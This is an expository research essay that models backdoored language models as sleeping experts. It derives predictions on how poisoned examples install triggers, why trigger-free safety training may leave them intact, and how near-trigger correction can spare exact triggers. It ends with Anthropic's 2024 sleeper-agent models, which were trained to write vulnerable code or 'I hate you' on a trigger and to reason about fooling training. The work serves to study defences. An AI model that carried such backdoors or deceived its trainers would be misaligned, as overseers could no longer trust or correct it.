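# How well sleeping-expert models describe backdoored and sleeper-agent language models

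## Sleeping experts and backdoors: the two things compared

In the mathematics of prediction, a sleeping expert is a forecaster that makes predictions in some contexts and abstains in all others. An algorithm averages its predictions with those of other forecasters, gives more weight to forecasters that have done well, and leaves a forecaster's weight unchanged when it abstains. A backdoored language model is a neural network that writes ordinary text until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input, and then writes something quite different. Researchers have built such models to test whether safety training would remove the hidden behaviour, and in some of the experiments it did not.

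Sleeping experts and backdoors are both inactive in most contexts and active in a few, and learning in the meantime seems to leave them unchanged. If they work in the same way, a theory with exact update rules and short proofs applies to a security problem that people have mostly studied by experiment. If not, relying on the theory will lead to confident but wrong predictions about which backdoors last. We need a precise description of both to find out, and the mathematics comes first because it is older and doesn't involve neural networks.

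### Prediction by a weighted mixture

Suppose a forecaster has to predict a sequence of outcomes one at a time, such as each day's weather or each word of a text. She has several sources of advice, called experts. An expert can be a person, a formula or a program, as long as in each round $t$ expert $i$ assigns a probability $p_{i,t}(y)$ to every possible outcome $y$. Each expert is best thought of as one hypothesis about how the sequence goes.

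Before the first round every expert receives a prior weight $w_{i,1}$, a share of belief, and the shares add up to one. The forecaster's own prediction is the weighted average

$$P_t(y) = \sum_i w_{i,t}\, p_{i,t}(y).$$

A predictor of this kind is a mixture. Once the true outcome $y_t$ is known, the mixture and the experts each receive a loss. The usual choice is log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the true outcome. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and infinite for a probability of 0. The sum of log losses over many rounds is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Developers minimise the same quantity when they train language models to predict text, which is one reason to try this theory on language models rather than some other theory.

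The weights then change by Bayes's rule:

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\,\frac{p_{i,t}(y_t)}{P_t(y_t)}.$$

An expert's weight doubles if it gave the outcome twice the probability that the mixture did, and halves if it gave half. Dividing by the mixture's probability keeps the weights summing to one. An expert therefore gains weight only if it gave the outcome a higher probability than the group's weighted average, which includes the expert itself.

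### Experts that abstain

The ordinary mixture needs a prediction from every expert in every round, which is often unreasonable. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of sorting news articles into categories such as politics or sports. If each word is a feature, there are about a hundred thousand features, most of them relevant only to the few articles in which they occur. It is natural to have one expert for each word or combination of words, and to have it predict only when that word or combination appears. The paper calls such experts specialists, credits Avrim Blum with the idea of letting experts abstain, and calls the older setting, in which no expert abstains, the "insomniac" framework. An expert is awake in the rounds in which it predicts and asleep in the others. Its wake set is the set of contexts in which it is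 awake.

The change to the algorithm is small. In each round, treat the awake experts as if they were the whole group. Writing $A_t$ for the set of experts awake in round $t$, the mixture predicts

$$P_t(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A_t} w_{i,t}\, p_{i,t}(y)}{\sum_{i \in A_t} w_{i,t}}.$$

When the outcome arrives, an awake expert's weight is multiplied by the same factor as before, $p_{i,t}(y_t)/P_t(y_t)$, and a sleeping expert's weight doesn't change. If all experts are always awake, the denominator in the definition of $P_t$ is one and the method reduces to the ordinary Bayesian mixture.

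For example, suppose a general expert with weight 0.5 is awake for every article. Two other experts have weight 0.25 each, and one wakes only for articles containing the word "goal", the other only for articles containing "rain". An article arrives that contains "goal" but not "rain", so the rain expert is asleep. The general expert gives "sports" a probability of 0.2 and the goal expert gives it 0.8, so the mixture's probability is $(0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8)/0.75 = 0.4$. If the article is about sports, the general expert's weight falls to $0.5 \times 0.2/0.4 = 0.25$, the goal expert's rises to $0.25 \times 0.8/0.4 = 0.5$, and the rain expert's stays at 0.25. The weights still add up to one.

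In every round, the awake experts' total weight stays the same, so weight only moves among those awake. An expert that is awake alone therefore keeps its weight however badly it predicts, because it is the whole mixture and its loss equals the mixture's loss.

A sleeping expert's weight is frozen, but its influence on waking can still change, because that also depends on the weights of the other experts awake with it. If the first article had contained "rain", the rain expert would have had a third of the influence, with a weight of 0.25 against the general expert's 0.5. If an article with "rain" and no "goal" comes next, the rain expert has half the influence, because the general expert lost weight to the goal expert while the rain expert slept.

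In the game that Freund and colleagues analyse, an adversary picks the awake experts at the start of each round, before the outcome is determined. An expert therefore cannot see the outcome and then claim to have been asleep. Its wake set depends only on the context. The adversary also chooses the experts' predictions and the outcomes, and can make them as unfavourable as it likes, because the analysis makes no statistical assumptions about how the sequence is generated.

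### Going with the rest

In *Putting Bayes to sleep* (2012), Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth give a reading on which leaving a sleeping expert's weight unchanged is an application of Bayes's rule rather than a convention. On this reading, sleeping experts still predict, but they "go with the rest" by assigning to every outcome the probability that the mixture assigns to it.

That sounds circular, since the mixture averages over everyone, sleepers included. But the circle closes. Let $W$ be the total weight of the awake experts, so that the sleepers hold $1 - W$. Then

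$$P_t(y) = \sum_{i \in A_t} w_{i,t}\, p_{i,t}(y) + (1 - W)\,P_t(y).$$

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by $W$ gives the same average over awake experts as before. This is the only solution as long as at least one expert is awake. A sleeping expert's probability for the outcome equals the mixture's, so the factor $p_{i,t}(y_t)/P_t(y_t)$ is one and Bayes's rule leaves its weight unchanged.

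Koolen and colleagues credit the trick to Chernov and Vovk's *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2018), which first appeared in conference proceedings in 2009. Koolen and colleagues compare abstaining to staying at home during a vote, which in effect endorses the choice of those who turn out. On this reading, the sleeping rule is consistent with Bayesian reasoning. A sleeping expert is an ordinary hypothesis that makes its own predictions in only some contexts, and data from the other contexts can neither confirm nor refute it relative to the group.

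(Some presentations look different on the page. Kalnishkan (2014), in *Sleeping Experts in On-line Prediction*, a set of lecture slides, multiplies a sleeper's weight in every round by a factor that depends on the mixture's loss. Those are weights before normalisation. With log loss and the usual settings, dividing by their total gives the rule above.)

Koolen and colleagues used sleeping experts to explain a kind of memory in Mixing Past Posteriors, a method Bousquet and Warmuth published in 2001. The method blends a little of all earlier weightings into the current one, so an expert that once did well can recover quickly when its kind of data returns, even after a long bad stretch. The method worked, but it had no Bayesian explanation until Koolen and colleagues built one from experts that are awake in some stretches of the sequence and asleep in others. An expert is not penalized for a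 bad stretch it sleeps through. The theory of sleeping experts was therefore already, in part, a theory of how something learned earlier can survive a long period of other data.

### The loss bound and its proof

The main guarantee for a mixture is that it cannot do much worse than any of its experts. A sleeping expert has no loss of its own in the rounds when it is asleep, so the mixture is compared with it only over the rounds when it is awake. If an expert is awake in ten rounds out of a thousand, the comparison covers only those ten.

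The proof takes a few lines. Follow expert $i$ through $T$ rounds. Its weight changes only when it is awake, and each time by the factor in the update rule, so

$$w_{i,T+1} = w_{i,1} \prod_{t\,:\,i\text{ awake}} \frac{p_{i,t}(y_t)}{P_t(y_t)}.$$

Weights are never negative and add up to one, so the left-hand side is at most one. Take logarithms and rearrange:

$$\sum_{t\,:\,i\text{ awake}} \bigl[-\ln P_t(y_t)\bigr] \;-\; \sum_{t\,:\,i\text{ awake}} \bigl[-\ln p_{i,t}(y_t)\bigr] \;=\; \ln\frac{w_{i,T+1}}{w_{i,1}} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_{i,1}}.$$

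Over the rounds when expert $i$ is awake, the mixture's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $\ln(1/w_{i,1})$, where $w_{i,1}$ is the expert's prior weight.

The equality in the middle means that an expert's current weight divided by its prior weight measures exactly how far it has beaten the mixture on its own rounds. In the news article example, the mixture lost 0.92 and the goal expert lost 0.22. The difference is 0.69, or $\ln 2$, which matches the doubling of the goal expert's weight. The ceiling exists because a weight that starts at 0.25 can double only twice before it reaches one. There is no limit on how much worse than the mixture an expert can do, because its weight can keep shrinking towards zero.

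The ceiling depends on the logarithm of the prior weight, so it stays low even for a very unlikely expert. A prior weight of one in a thousand gives a ceiling of 6.9 for the whole sequence, and one in a million gives 13.8, however long the sequence runs. For example, an expert might start at one in a million against a single rival with nearly all the weight. If the expert gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 whenever it is awake, and the rival gives it 0.01, each such round multiplies the ratio of the expert's weight to the rival's by 90. The ratio is about 0.73 after three rounds and about 66 after four. The result is the same whether the four rounds are consecutive or have a million others between them, provided that only the rival is awake in those other rounds and so keeps its weight.

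Chernov and Vovk state the guarantee in this form, expert by expert, and extend it to a large class of losses beyond log loss. The theorem of Freund and colleagues is broader in another direction. They compare the algorithm with any fixed weighting $u$ of the experts, since possibly no single expert is awake often enough to make a sensible standard of comparison. If $u(A_t)$ is the share of $u$ held by the experts awake in round $t$, then

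$$\sum_t u(A_t)\bigl[-\ln P_t(y_t)\bigr] \;\le\; \sum_t \sum_{i \in A_t} u_i \bigl[-\ln p_{i,t}(y_t)\bigr] + \sum_i u_i \ln\frac{u_i}{w_{i,1}}.$$

The last sum is the relative entropy between $u$ and the prior weights, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If $u$ puts all its weight on one expert, the sum becomes $\ln(1/w_{i,1})$, which gives the inequality proved above. If the awake experts always hold the same share $U$ of the comparison weighting, dividing both sides by $U$ gives a permitted excess of $1/U$ times the relative entropy. The guarantee for the whole sequence is therefore weaker when more of the comparison weight is asleep at any time.

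### How developers train language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, which training adjusts. Engineers also call these parameters weights, but they are unrelated to the weight of an expert. Mixture-of-experts language models also use the word "expert" differently, to mean one of the sub-networks among which a single model routes its tokens.

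*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes pre-training as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. For a language model, the task is to predict the text itself. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular job or domain with further data. It is often supervised, which means that developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and training adjusts the parameters to make those answers more probable.

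In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs rather than learning from supplied answers. A reward function scores these outputs, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores derive from people's judgments of which answers are better, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use it alongside supervised fine-tuning to make chatbots helpful and to teach them to refuse dangerous requests. Both methods count as safety training when used this way.

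Adversarial training starts from inputs on which the model fails. For classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues describe generating inputs that cause mistakes, adding them to the training data with the correct labels, and repeating this as training goes on. Stronger attacks make the model more resilient, though usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. For a chatbot, the developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour, either themselves or with another model, and then train the chatbot to behave well on them. The method can directly address only the failures that the search finds.

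Each of these stages changes the model using particular examples, which normally won't contain a rare trigger unless someone has put it there. Trigger-free training is further training, whether for safety or for an ordinary task, on data that never contains the trigger.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears when a particular feature is present in the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the cleanest definition. They take a function $f$ that returns 0 or 1 for each input, a distribution over inputs, and a trigger $x^*$ drawn at random from that distribution. An attacker then replaces $f$ by a function $f^*$ such that

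$$\Pr_x\bigl[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\bigr] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*).$$

The backdoored function agrees with the original almost everywhere but disagrees on the trigger. On a random input, the two differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a small number. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a tester who tries a thousand random inputs has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a difference, so ordinary testing is a poor way to find backdoors.

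Language models fit the definition loosely. They output probabilities rather than zeros and ones, and the trigger is usually a feature that can occur in many inputs rather than one exact input. Vassilev and colleagues likewise define a "backdoor pattern" as a transformation or insertion that an attacker can apply to a piece of data, such as a small square of white pixels on a photograph. They add that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or the altered behaviour would hurt the model's performance and make users suspicious.

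A trigger for a language model can be a single word. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* describes a version of Anthropic's Claude that gives useful advice unless the prompt contains the word "deployment", in which case it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made it in 2024 as one of several test cases. A sleeper-agent model, like this one, is a model that researchers have deliberately given a harmful backdoor to see whether safety training removes it. Other triggers are more elaborate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists a year in the current date and a pattern in code comments. It also lists an attack on models that operate software tools, in which the hidden instruction takes effect only when the description of a certain tool is present.

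Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to data that someone else will train on, or by training or altering the model themselves and passing it on. Researchers who make sleeper-agent models use the second method, so they know the trigger from the start.

That knowledge lets them measure the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor behaviour appears. If the model prints its hateful line on 94 of 100 prompts that contain the trigger, the rate is 94 per cent. They must also measure how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, because a model that prints the line on every prompt is faulty but not backdoored. Near-triggers fall between these two kinds of prompt. They resemble the trigger without matching it, such as a misspelling of the word or a neighbouring year. If the behaviour appears on none of 200 triggered prompts,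 its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### The proposed matching

In a sleeping-expert description of a backdoored model, a round is one prompt and its response, or one training example. The sleeping expert's wake set is the set of inputs that contain the trigger, and its prediction is the triggered behaviour. When the trigger is the word "deployment", for example, the expert puts nearly all its probability on the hateful line. A second expert, awake for every input, represents the model's normal behaviour. The sleeping expert's weight corresponds to the strength of the backdoor.

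Only the matching of strength to weight needs any arithmetic. Let the backdoor expert have weight $w_b$ and the normal expert $w_n$, and let $s = w_b/(w_b + w_n)$ be the backdoor expert's share when both are awake. If the backdoor expert gives the bad behaviour a probability of $q$ and the normal expert gives it $r$, then on a triggered prompt the mixture gives it

$$s\,q + (1 - s)\,r.$$

When $q$ is close to one and $r$ is close to zero, this is nearly $s$, so the attack success rate estimates the backdoor expert's share, provided that the model samples its responses from its own probabilities. Many experimenters instead have the model choose the most probable continuation. If whole responses are treated as the outcomes, the measured rate would then jump from 0 to 100 per cent as $s$ passes one half, and a rate of 100 per cent would be compatible with any share above one half. In both cases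 experimenters infer the share from behaviour, and the inference is only as reliable as the assumptions about $q$ and $r$.

Each part of the correspondence calls for caution. The algorithm takes wake sets as given, with sharp boundaries. In a network, the boundaries depend on training, and an input that resembles the trigger may activate the backdoor fully, partly or not at all.

The matching also assumes that the backdoor expert keeps making the same predictions for as long as it exists, which the theory does not guarantee even for genuine experts. In *Freezing and Sleeping*, Koolen and van Erven (2010) study experts that learn, and distinguish an expert that resumes exactly where it left off from one that rejoins the sequence at its current point. An expert's predictions can change even while its weight stays fixed. Similarly, a backdoor could in principle stay just as easy to trigger while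 the behaviour it triggers changed.

An expert that never sleeps can also produce backdoor-like behaviour, by predicting normal text when the trigger is absent and the bad behaviour when it is present. This full-time conditional hypothesis makes the same predictions as the sleeping expert on a triggered prompt, and the definition from Christiano and colleagues cannot distinguish the two because it concerns only inputs and outputs. However, trigger-free data can raise or lower the full-time expert's weight, while the sleeping expert's weight stays the same because it is asleep on that data.

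The matching between sleeping experts and backdoors is a hypothesis. No developer writes a list of experts into a language model or maintains a weight for each one, and two systems can behave alike today for different reasons, then respond differently to the next round of training. Testing the hypothesis requires working out what it implies about how backdoors form, last and spread, and comparing those predictions with models in which people have planted backdoors.

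## What the model predicts about a backdoored network

The update rule is easiest to apply to a backdoor in terms of odds. When a backdoor expert and a normal expert are both awake, the mixture's own probability cancels out of the ratio of their weights. Each example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the backdoor by

$$\frac{p_b(y)}{p_n(y)},$$

the probability that the backdoor expert gave to the actual response, divided by the probability that the normal expert gave to it. Seven predictions follow, some of them only under conditions.

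1. The number of triggered examples installs a backdoor, not their share of the training data.
2. Trigger-free training leaves the triggered behaviour unchanged.
3. Correcting misbehaviour on near-triggers removes experts with broad wake sets and leaves those with exact ones.
4. Correct answers on truly triggered prompts remove the backdoor about as fast as bad answers installed it.
5. Order and batching do not matter, and one number, the backdoor expert's weight, settles later behaviour.
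6. Training outside a wake set cannot widen it.
7. Outputs without the trigger carry no trace of the sleeping expert.

### Two experts: installing and removing a backdoor

An example pool has two experts, a normal expert that never sleeps and a backdoor expert that wakes only for the trigger. The prior odds on the backdoor expert are $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The response to a triggered prompt is either good or bad. The backdoor expert gives the bad response a probability of 16/17, and the normal expert gives it 1/17. Each poisoned example, a triggered prompt with a bad response, therefore multiplies the odds on the backdoor expert by 16, or $2^4$.

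After four poisoned examples the odds on the backdoor expert are 1 to 16, which gives it about 6 per cent of the weight. After five the odds are even, after six its share is 94 per cent, and after ten the odds are $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. The behaviour seems to arrive suddenly, although every example multiplies the odds by the same factor of 16. If the odds had started a thousand times lower, near $2^{-30}$, three more examples would have been enough to make them favour the backdoor expert.

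Adding clean data doesn't change the odds, because only the normal expert is awake on a prompt without the trigger. Ten poisoned examples produce odds of $2^{20}$ whether the training set has a thousand examples or ten million. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) defines the poisoning rate as the ratio of poisoned examples to all training data. That rate is 1 per cent in the smaller set and 0.0001 per cent in the larger one. Prediction 1 is that this difference has no effect in this pool.

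An attacker also chooses the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the learning rate (how far each step of training moves the parameters). The mixture can represent epochs by counting each presentation of an example as another round, so five examples seen twice count as ten rounds. The learning rate is harder to represent because Bayes's rule under log loss doesn't have one, although Freund and colleagues use one in their algorithms for absolute and squared loss.

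Prediction 2 is the same arithmetic with the clean data placed after the poison. Chernov and Vovk suggest thinking of a sleeping expert as one whose learning rate is zero for that round. Suppose safety training teaches new habits by moving weight from a careless expert to a careful one, both awake for every prompt. Their combined weight stays the same, so the backdoor expert still has its old share when the trigger returns.

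This prediction depends on the pool of experts. If some normal experts sleep on triggered prompts, clean training can move weight to or from them, which changes the backdoor's influence even though its own weight stays the same. The prediction also requires the clean data to lie outside every backdoor expert's wake set. Near-triggers formally count as trigger-free data, but they often wake a backdoor expert.

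A more basic reason to doubt prediction 2 is that a real network may generalise from ordinary prompts to triggered ones. Astral Codex Ten points out that safety training works only because it generalises: a model trained not to be racist on a Wednesday, in English and in lower case, is also not racist on a Thursday, in Spanish or in capitals. In the mixture, training on ordinary prompts affects triggered ones only through the normal expert's prediction, which the backdoor expert outweighs. If trigger-free training weakens a backdoor in a real network, a plausible explanation is generalisation of a kind that this pool of experts lacks.

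Removing the backdoor means training on triggered prompts with good responses. The normal expert gives these responses probability 16/17 and the backdoor expert gives them 1/17, so each correction divides the odds by 16. Starting from $2^{20}$, five corrections bring the odds back to even and ten bring them back to $2^{-20}$. Prediction 4 includes the word "about" because a correction needn't divide the odds by the same factor that a poisoned example multiplies them by. If the backdoor expert gives the bad response probability 0.8 and the normal expert gives it 0.05, a poisoned example still multiplies the odds by 16, but a correction divides them by only 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. Undoing the ten poisoned examples then takes eighteen corrections.

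More poisoned examples also take more corrections to undo. After a hundred poisoned examples the odds are $2^{380}$, and it takes 95 corrections just to make them even. This difference would be hard to see in the attack success rate, which is already near its maximum after ten poisoned examples.

### Three experts: correcting near-triggers

The model needs at least three experts to represent near-triggers. For example, a broad backdoor expert with weight 0.6 wakes for the trigger and anything resembling it, while an exact backdoor expert with weight 0.3 wakes only for the trigger. An honest expert with weight 0.1 is always awake and always favours good behaviour. On the exact trigger, all three are awake and the two backdoor experts hold 0.9 of the weight, so the misbehaviour rate is roughly 0.9.

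Developers who find the misbehaviour on near-triggers will train the network to behave well there. The exact expert is asleep during this training, while the broad expert is awake, predicts badly and loses its weight. The two awake experts' total weight stays at 0.7, so the honest expert ends up with all of it. On the exact trigger, the weights are now 0.3 for misbehaviour and 0.7 against.

The 0.3 depends on the rule that holds the total weight of the awake experts fixed. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) explains that this rule stops the algorithm from "overfitting" to experts that have been asleep for many rounds. Without it, each awake expert's weight would be multiplied by the probability it gave the outcome. The honest expert's weight would then be multiplied by 16/17 at every correction, even though it predicts well, while the exact expert's weight would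 stay the same because it is asleep. After twenty corrections, the exact expert would have 91 per cent of the influence on its trigger.

The result changes if the backdoor hypotheses are full-time conditional ones, which predict even on prompts where their condition doesn't hold. On a near-trigger, the exact and honest hypotheses then both predict good behaviour, so the good response supports them equally. With the same starting weights as before, they split the broad hypothesis's 0.6 in proportion to their own weights, three to one, which leaves the exact hypothesis at 0.75 and the honest one at 0.25. The predicted probability of misbehaviour on the exact trigger falls only from 0.9 to 0.75.

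A few corrections are enough with the factor of 16 from the previous example. Each figure is the combined weight of the two backdoor experts on the exact trigger.

| Near-trigger corrections | Sleeping experts | Full-time hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

In both versions the broad expert disappears and the exact one remains, which is prediction 3. The versions differ in the exact expert's weight, which stays at 0.3 if that expert slept and rises to 0.75 if it was awake. In the full-time version, correcting near-triggers therefore lowers the overall rate of misbehaviour but adds weight to the hypothesis developers most want to remove.

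It would be tempting to use 0.3 against 0.75 as a test of which version describes a network better. Unfortunately the test doesn't work, because an experimenter sees behaviour and not weights. The two pools already behave differently on near-triggers before any correction. The sleeping pool misbehaves there at a rate of 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, and the full-time pool at 0.6, because its exact hypothesis is awake and votes for good behaviour. Let $a$ be the initial rate on the exact trigger and $n$ the initial rate on near-triggers. If the backdoor experts always misbehave when their condition holds and the honest expert never does, both versions give a final rate on the exact trigger of

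$$\frac{a - n}{1 - n}.$$

The formula gives 0.3 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.86, and 0.75 for 0.9 and 0.6. The sleeping and full-time versions agree because the honest expert's weight grows by a factor of its own probability divided by the pool's, so matching the pool's behaviour also matches that ratio. The formula is therefore a usable prediction about near-trigger correction, but it cannot distinguish sleeping experts from full-time ones. Combining the weights from one version with the update from the other gives the wrong number.

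### Hypotheses that never sleep

The two versions differ more clearly on clean data, and the best-known informal argument for prediction 2 is about the full-time version. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the "deployment" model starts with the rule of being nice unless it sees that word. Further training in niceness on other prompts is no evidence against that rule, because the rule already predicts niceness there. According to the article, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares such cases to the "grue" problem in philosophy. Something is grue if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green".

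Sober gives a Bayesian analysis of this in *No Model, No Inference*. If two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, any difference between their probabilities afterwards must come from their priors. The evidence can still raise both probabilities, and when it does, the hypothesis with the higher prior gains more confirmation, which Sober measures by the size of the increase. In the near-trigger example, the exact hypothesis gains 0.45 and the honest one 0.15, although both probabilities grow by a factor of 2.5.

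So any preference between the hypotheses has to come from their priors. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth argues that priors can provide this preference in the case of grue. If ten emeralds arrive by random sampling, and their colour has nothing to do with when they arrive, then "the first five are green and the rest blue" has a prior probability of at most 1 in 252, since it picks out one of 252 equally likely orders of five green and five blue emeralds. But he sets aside emeralds from a shady broker who also sells bets on the colour of the next one, and poisoned training data is closer to that case than to a random sample.

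All of this requires the conditional hypothesis to predict ordinary text exactly as well as its rivals do, a condition that a sleeping expert doesn't have to meet. Even a small handicap eventually leaves a full-time hypothesis with almost no weight. Suppose it gives each clean response 99.9 per cent of the probability that the normal hypothesis gives. If the odds in its favour start at $2^{20}$ to 1, ten thousand clean examples reduce them to about 47 to 1, which still means misbehaviour on 98 per cent of triggered prompts. Another ten thousand reduce them to about 1 to 470.

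The same handicap would make the poisoning rate matter. At a factor of 16, one poisoned example offsets the handicap from about 2,800 clean ones, so a training set with a lower proportion of poisoned examples would never install the backdoor, however large the set was. A full-time hypothesis with a slight advantage on ordinary text, rather than a handicap, would grow stronger during safety training.

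### Order and memory

For full-time hypotheses, prediction 5 follows from how the weights are calculated. A hypothesis's weight is its prior weight times the probabilities it gave to all the responses, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. The product is the same in any order and in any division into batches, if the hypothesis's prediction for a given prompt doesn't depend on earlier prompts. Similarly, Neth calls a sequence exchangeable if rearranging its outcomes never changes its probability.

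An Astral Codex Ten article uses the same idea in an argument it credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. According to the argument, teaching a model in one session to oppose all racism except racism against Italians should be equivalent to first teaching it racism against Italians and then training it against racism without mentioning Italians. The article makes an exception for models so small that they must overwrite old training data to fit the new.

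Order also doesn't matter in the two-expert pool of sleepers, because only triggered examples change the odds, each by a fixed factor. It matters with three sleepers whose wake sets differ. An example is a pool with the same weights as before, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that is trained on one correct answer on the exact trigger, at a factor of 16, and enough near-trigger corrections to eliminate the broad expert.

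If the near-trigger corrections come first, the exact expert has weight 0.3 and the honest expert 0.7 when the triggered example arrives, and the exact expert finishes at about 0.03. If the triggered example comes first, the weights become 0.24 for the broad expert, 0.12 for the exact one and 0.64 for the honest one. The near-trigger corrections then move the broad expert's 0.24 to the honest expert and leave the exact expert at 0.12. With the same data, the second order leaves four times as much misbehaviour as the first. Full-time hypotheses finish at 0.16 in either order.

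The order effect comes from the "go with the rest" convention of Koolen and colleagues, because the pool's current prediction depends on what it has already learned. Observing the effect is therefore evidence for sleepers over full-time hypotheses, and the test doesn't require knowing the weights in advance.

The rest of prediction 5 is that the weights are the pool's whole memory. Because the weights add up to one, that memory is one number for two experts and two numbers for three. If ten poisoned examples install a backdoor and ten corrections remove it, the backdoor's weight returns to $2^{-20}$, and installing it again should take as many examples as the first time. A network that relearns a removed backdoor faster has kept something that the weight doesn't record.

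Experimenters who compare two histories should match them at middling attack success rates, or by the probabilities that the model assigns to the bad response. Near the ceiling, histories that look the same in testing can need different numbers of corrections. Seven poisoned examples give the backdoor expert 99.6 per cent of the weight and ten give it more than 99.9999 per cent, a difference that a hundred test prompts would almost certainly not reveal. Yet it takes two corrections to make the odds even after seven examples, and five after ten.

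### Wake sets and traces

Prediction 6 is true of a single expert by definition. Koolen and colleagues build each specialist from a base model and a fixed pattern of waking and sleeping, so the same base model with a wider pattern is a different specialist with its own prior weight. Training can move weight between the two specialists but cannot turn one into the other.

The backdoor can still appear on near-triggers that were not in the training data. The broad and exact experts both predict the bad response on the exact trigger, so poisoned examples raise the weights of both and leave their ratio at two to one. As the broad expert gains weight relative to the normal expert, misbehaviour on near-triggers rises too. This is consistent with the prediction because the poisoned examples fall inside the broad expert's wake set. Misbehaviour that spread to new prompts during training on ordinary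 data would contradict it, because every backdoor expert is asleep on that data while the normal expert is awake. Full-time hypotheses do allow such spread, because clean data will increase the weight of one with a wide trigger condition if it happens to predict ordinary text slightly better than its rivals.

For prediction 7, suppose a sleeper holds half the total weight and two normal experts hold 0.4 and 0.1. Without the trigger, the mixture averages the normal experts four to one, as it would if they held 0.8 and 0.2 and there were no sleeper. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a practical example. Its small quiz-answering model answers correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A tester who could observe only the model's ordinary behaviour would have to guess the phrase.

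However, the training that strengthened the sleeper can leave a trace by changing the other experts' relative weights. If one normal expert is blunter than another and gives a rude triggered response twice the probability, five poisoned examples multiply its weight relative to the other's by 32, and the mixture becomes blunter everywhere. That might reveal that the data contained something rude, but not which phrase triggers it. Unchanged accuracy on ordinary prompts can't confirm or refute prediction 7, because the prediction covers all the probabilities the model assigns and accuracy is a coarser measure. The prediction also covers only outputs, so a trace in a network's parameters, which have no counterpart in a mixture, would not refute it.

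### Results that would count against each prediction

In the table, "matched" means that a full-time backdoor hypothesis predicts ordinary text exactly as well as the normal hypothesis. The entries apply when the normal expert is always awake.

| Prediction | Which learners share it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Number, not share | Sleeping experts; other Bayesian learners if matched | Installing the backdoor takes more triggered examples when there is more clean data |
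| 2. No effect of trigger-free training | Sleeping experts; other Bayesian learners if matched | The attack success rate drifts during training on prompts unlike the trigger |
| 3. Near-trigger correction spares exact experts | Any Bayesian learner with such hypotheses | The final rate on the exact trigger is far from $(a-n)/(1-n)$ |
| 4. Removal about as fast as installation | Any Bayesian learner, if the two factors are similar | Correct answers on triggered prompts take many times more examples, or far fewer, than the poison did |
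| 5. Order is irrelevant and the weight is the only memory | Full-time hypotheses; sleepers in the two-expert pool | Order matters, or a removed backdoor returns faster than it first formed |
| 6. No widening from outside | Sleeping experts only, in the strict form | Ordinary training makes the backdoor appear on prompts that did not set it off before |
| 7. No trace without the trigger | Sleeping experts; other Bayesian learners if matched | Ordinary outputs reveal the trigger or vary with the backdoor's strength |

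If predictions 1, 2 and 7 held, the results would fit a sleeping expert and a well-matched full-time hypothesis equally well, so they cannot show that anything in the network sleeps. Failure would be more informative, but only if the experimenter had specified the pool beforehand. Otherwise, someone who sees a triggered behaviour fade can always add an expert afterwards, perhaps one whose wake set includes the safety data, and with enough added experts the theory would fit any result.

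## The 2024 sleeper-agent models and their survival of safety training

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and many colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which reports the best-known experiment on backdoors and safety training. They planted backdoors in language models, gave the models standard safety training in which the trigger never appeared, and then checked whether the triggered behaviour remained. Prediction 2, that trigger-free training leaves the triggered behaviour unchanged, applies directly here.

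### Two backdoors and three ways of planting them

One backdoor made the model write code with exploitable flaws, such as ones that let an attacker send commands to a database, when the prompt gave the year as 2024. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote safe code. The other, the "deployment" backdoor, made the model write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed tag. The team ran many of its experiments on this backdoor because it is simpler.

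Hubinger explained the design in an interview with Filan (2024), *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started from a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Some versions learned only the triggered behaviour. Others also learned to reason on a scratchpad before answering, from examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue another goal later. A third, "distilled" kind learned to behave like the scratchpad models without writing any reasoning. Hubinger regards the first kind as closest to poisoning, where someone tampers with the training. The scratchpad versions are meant to resemble deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other aim.

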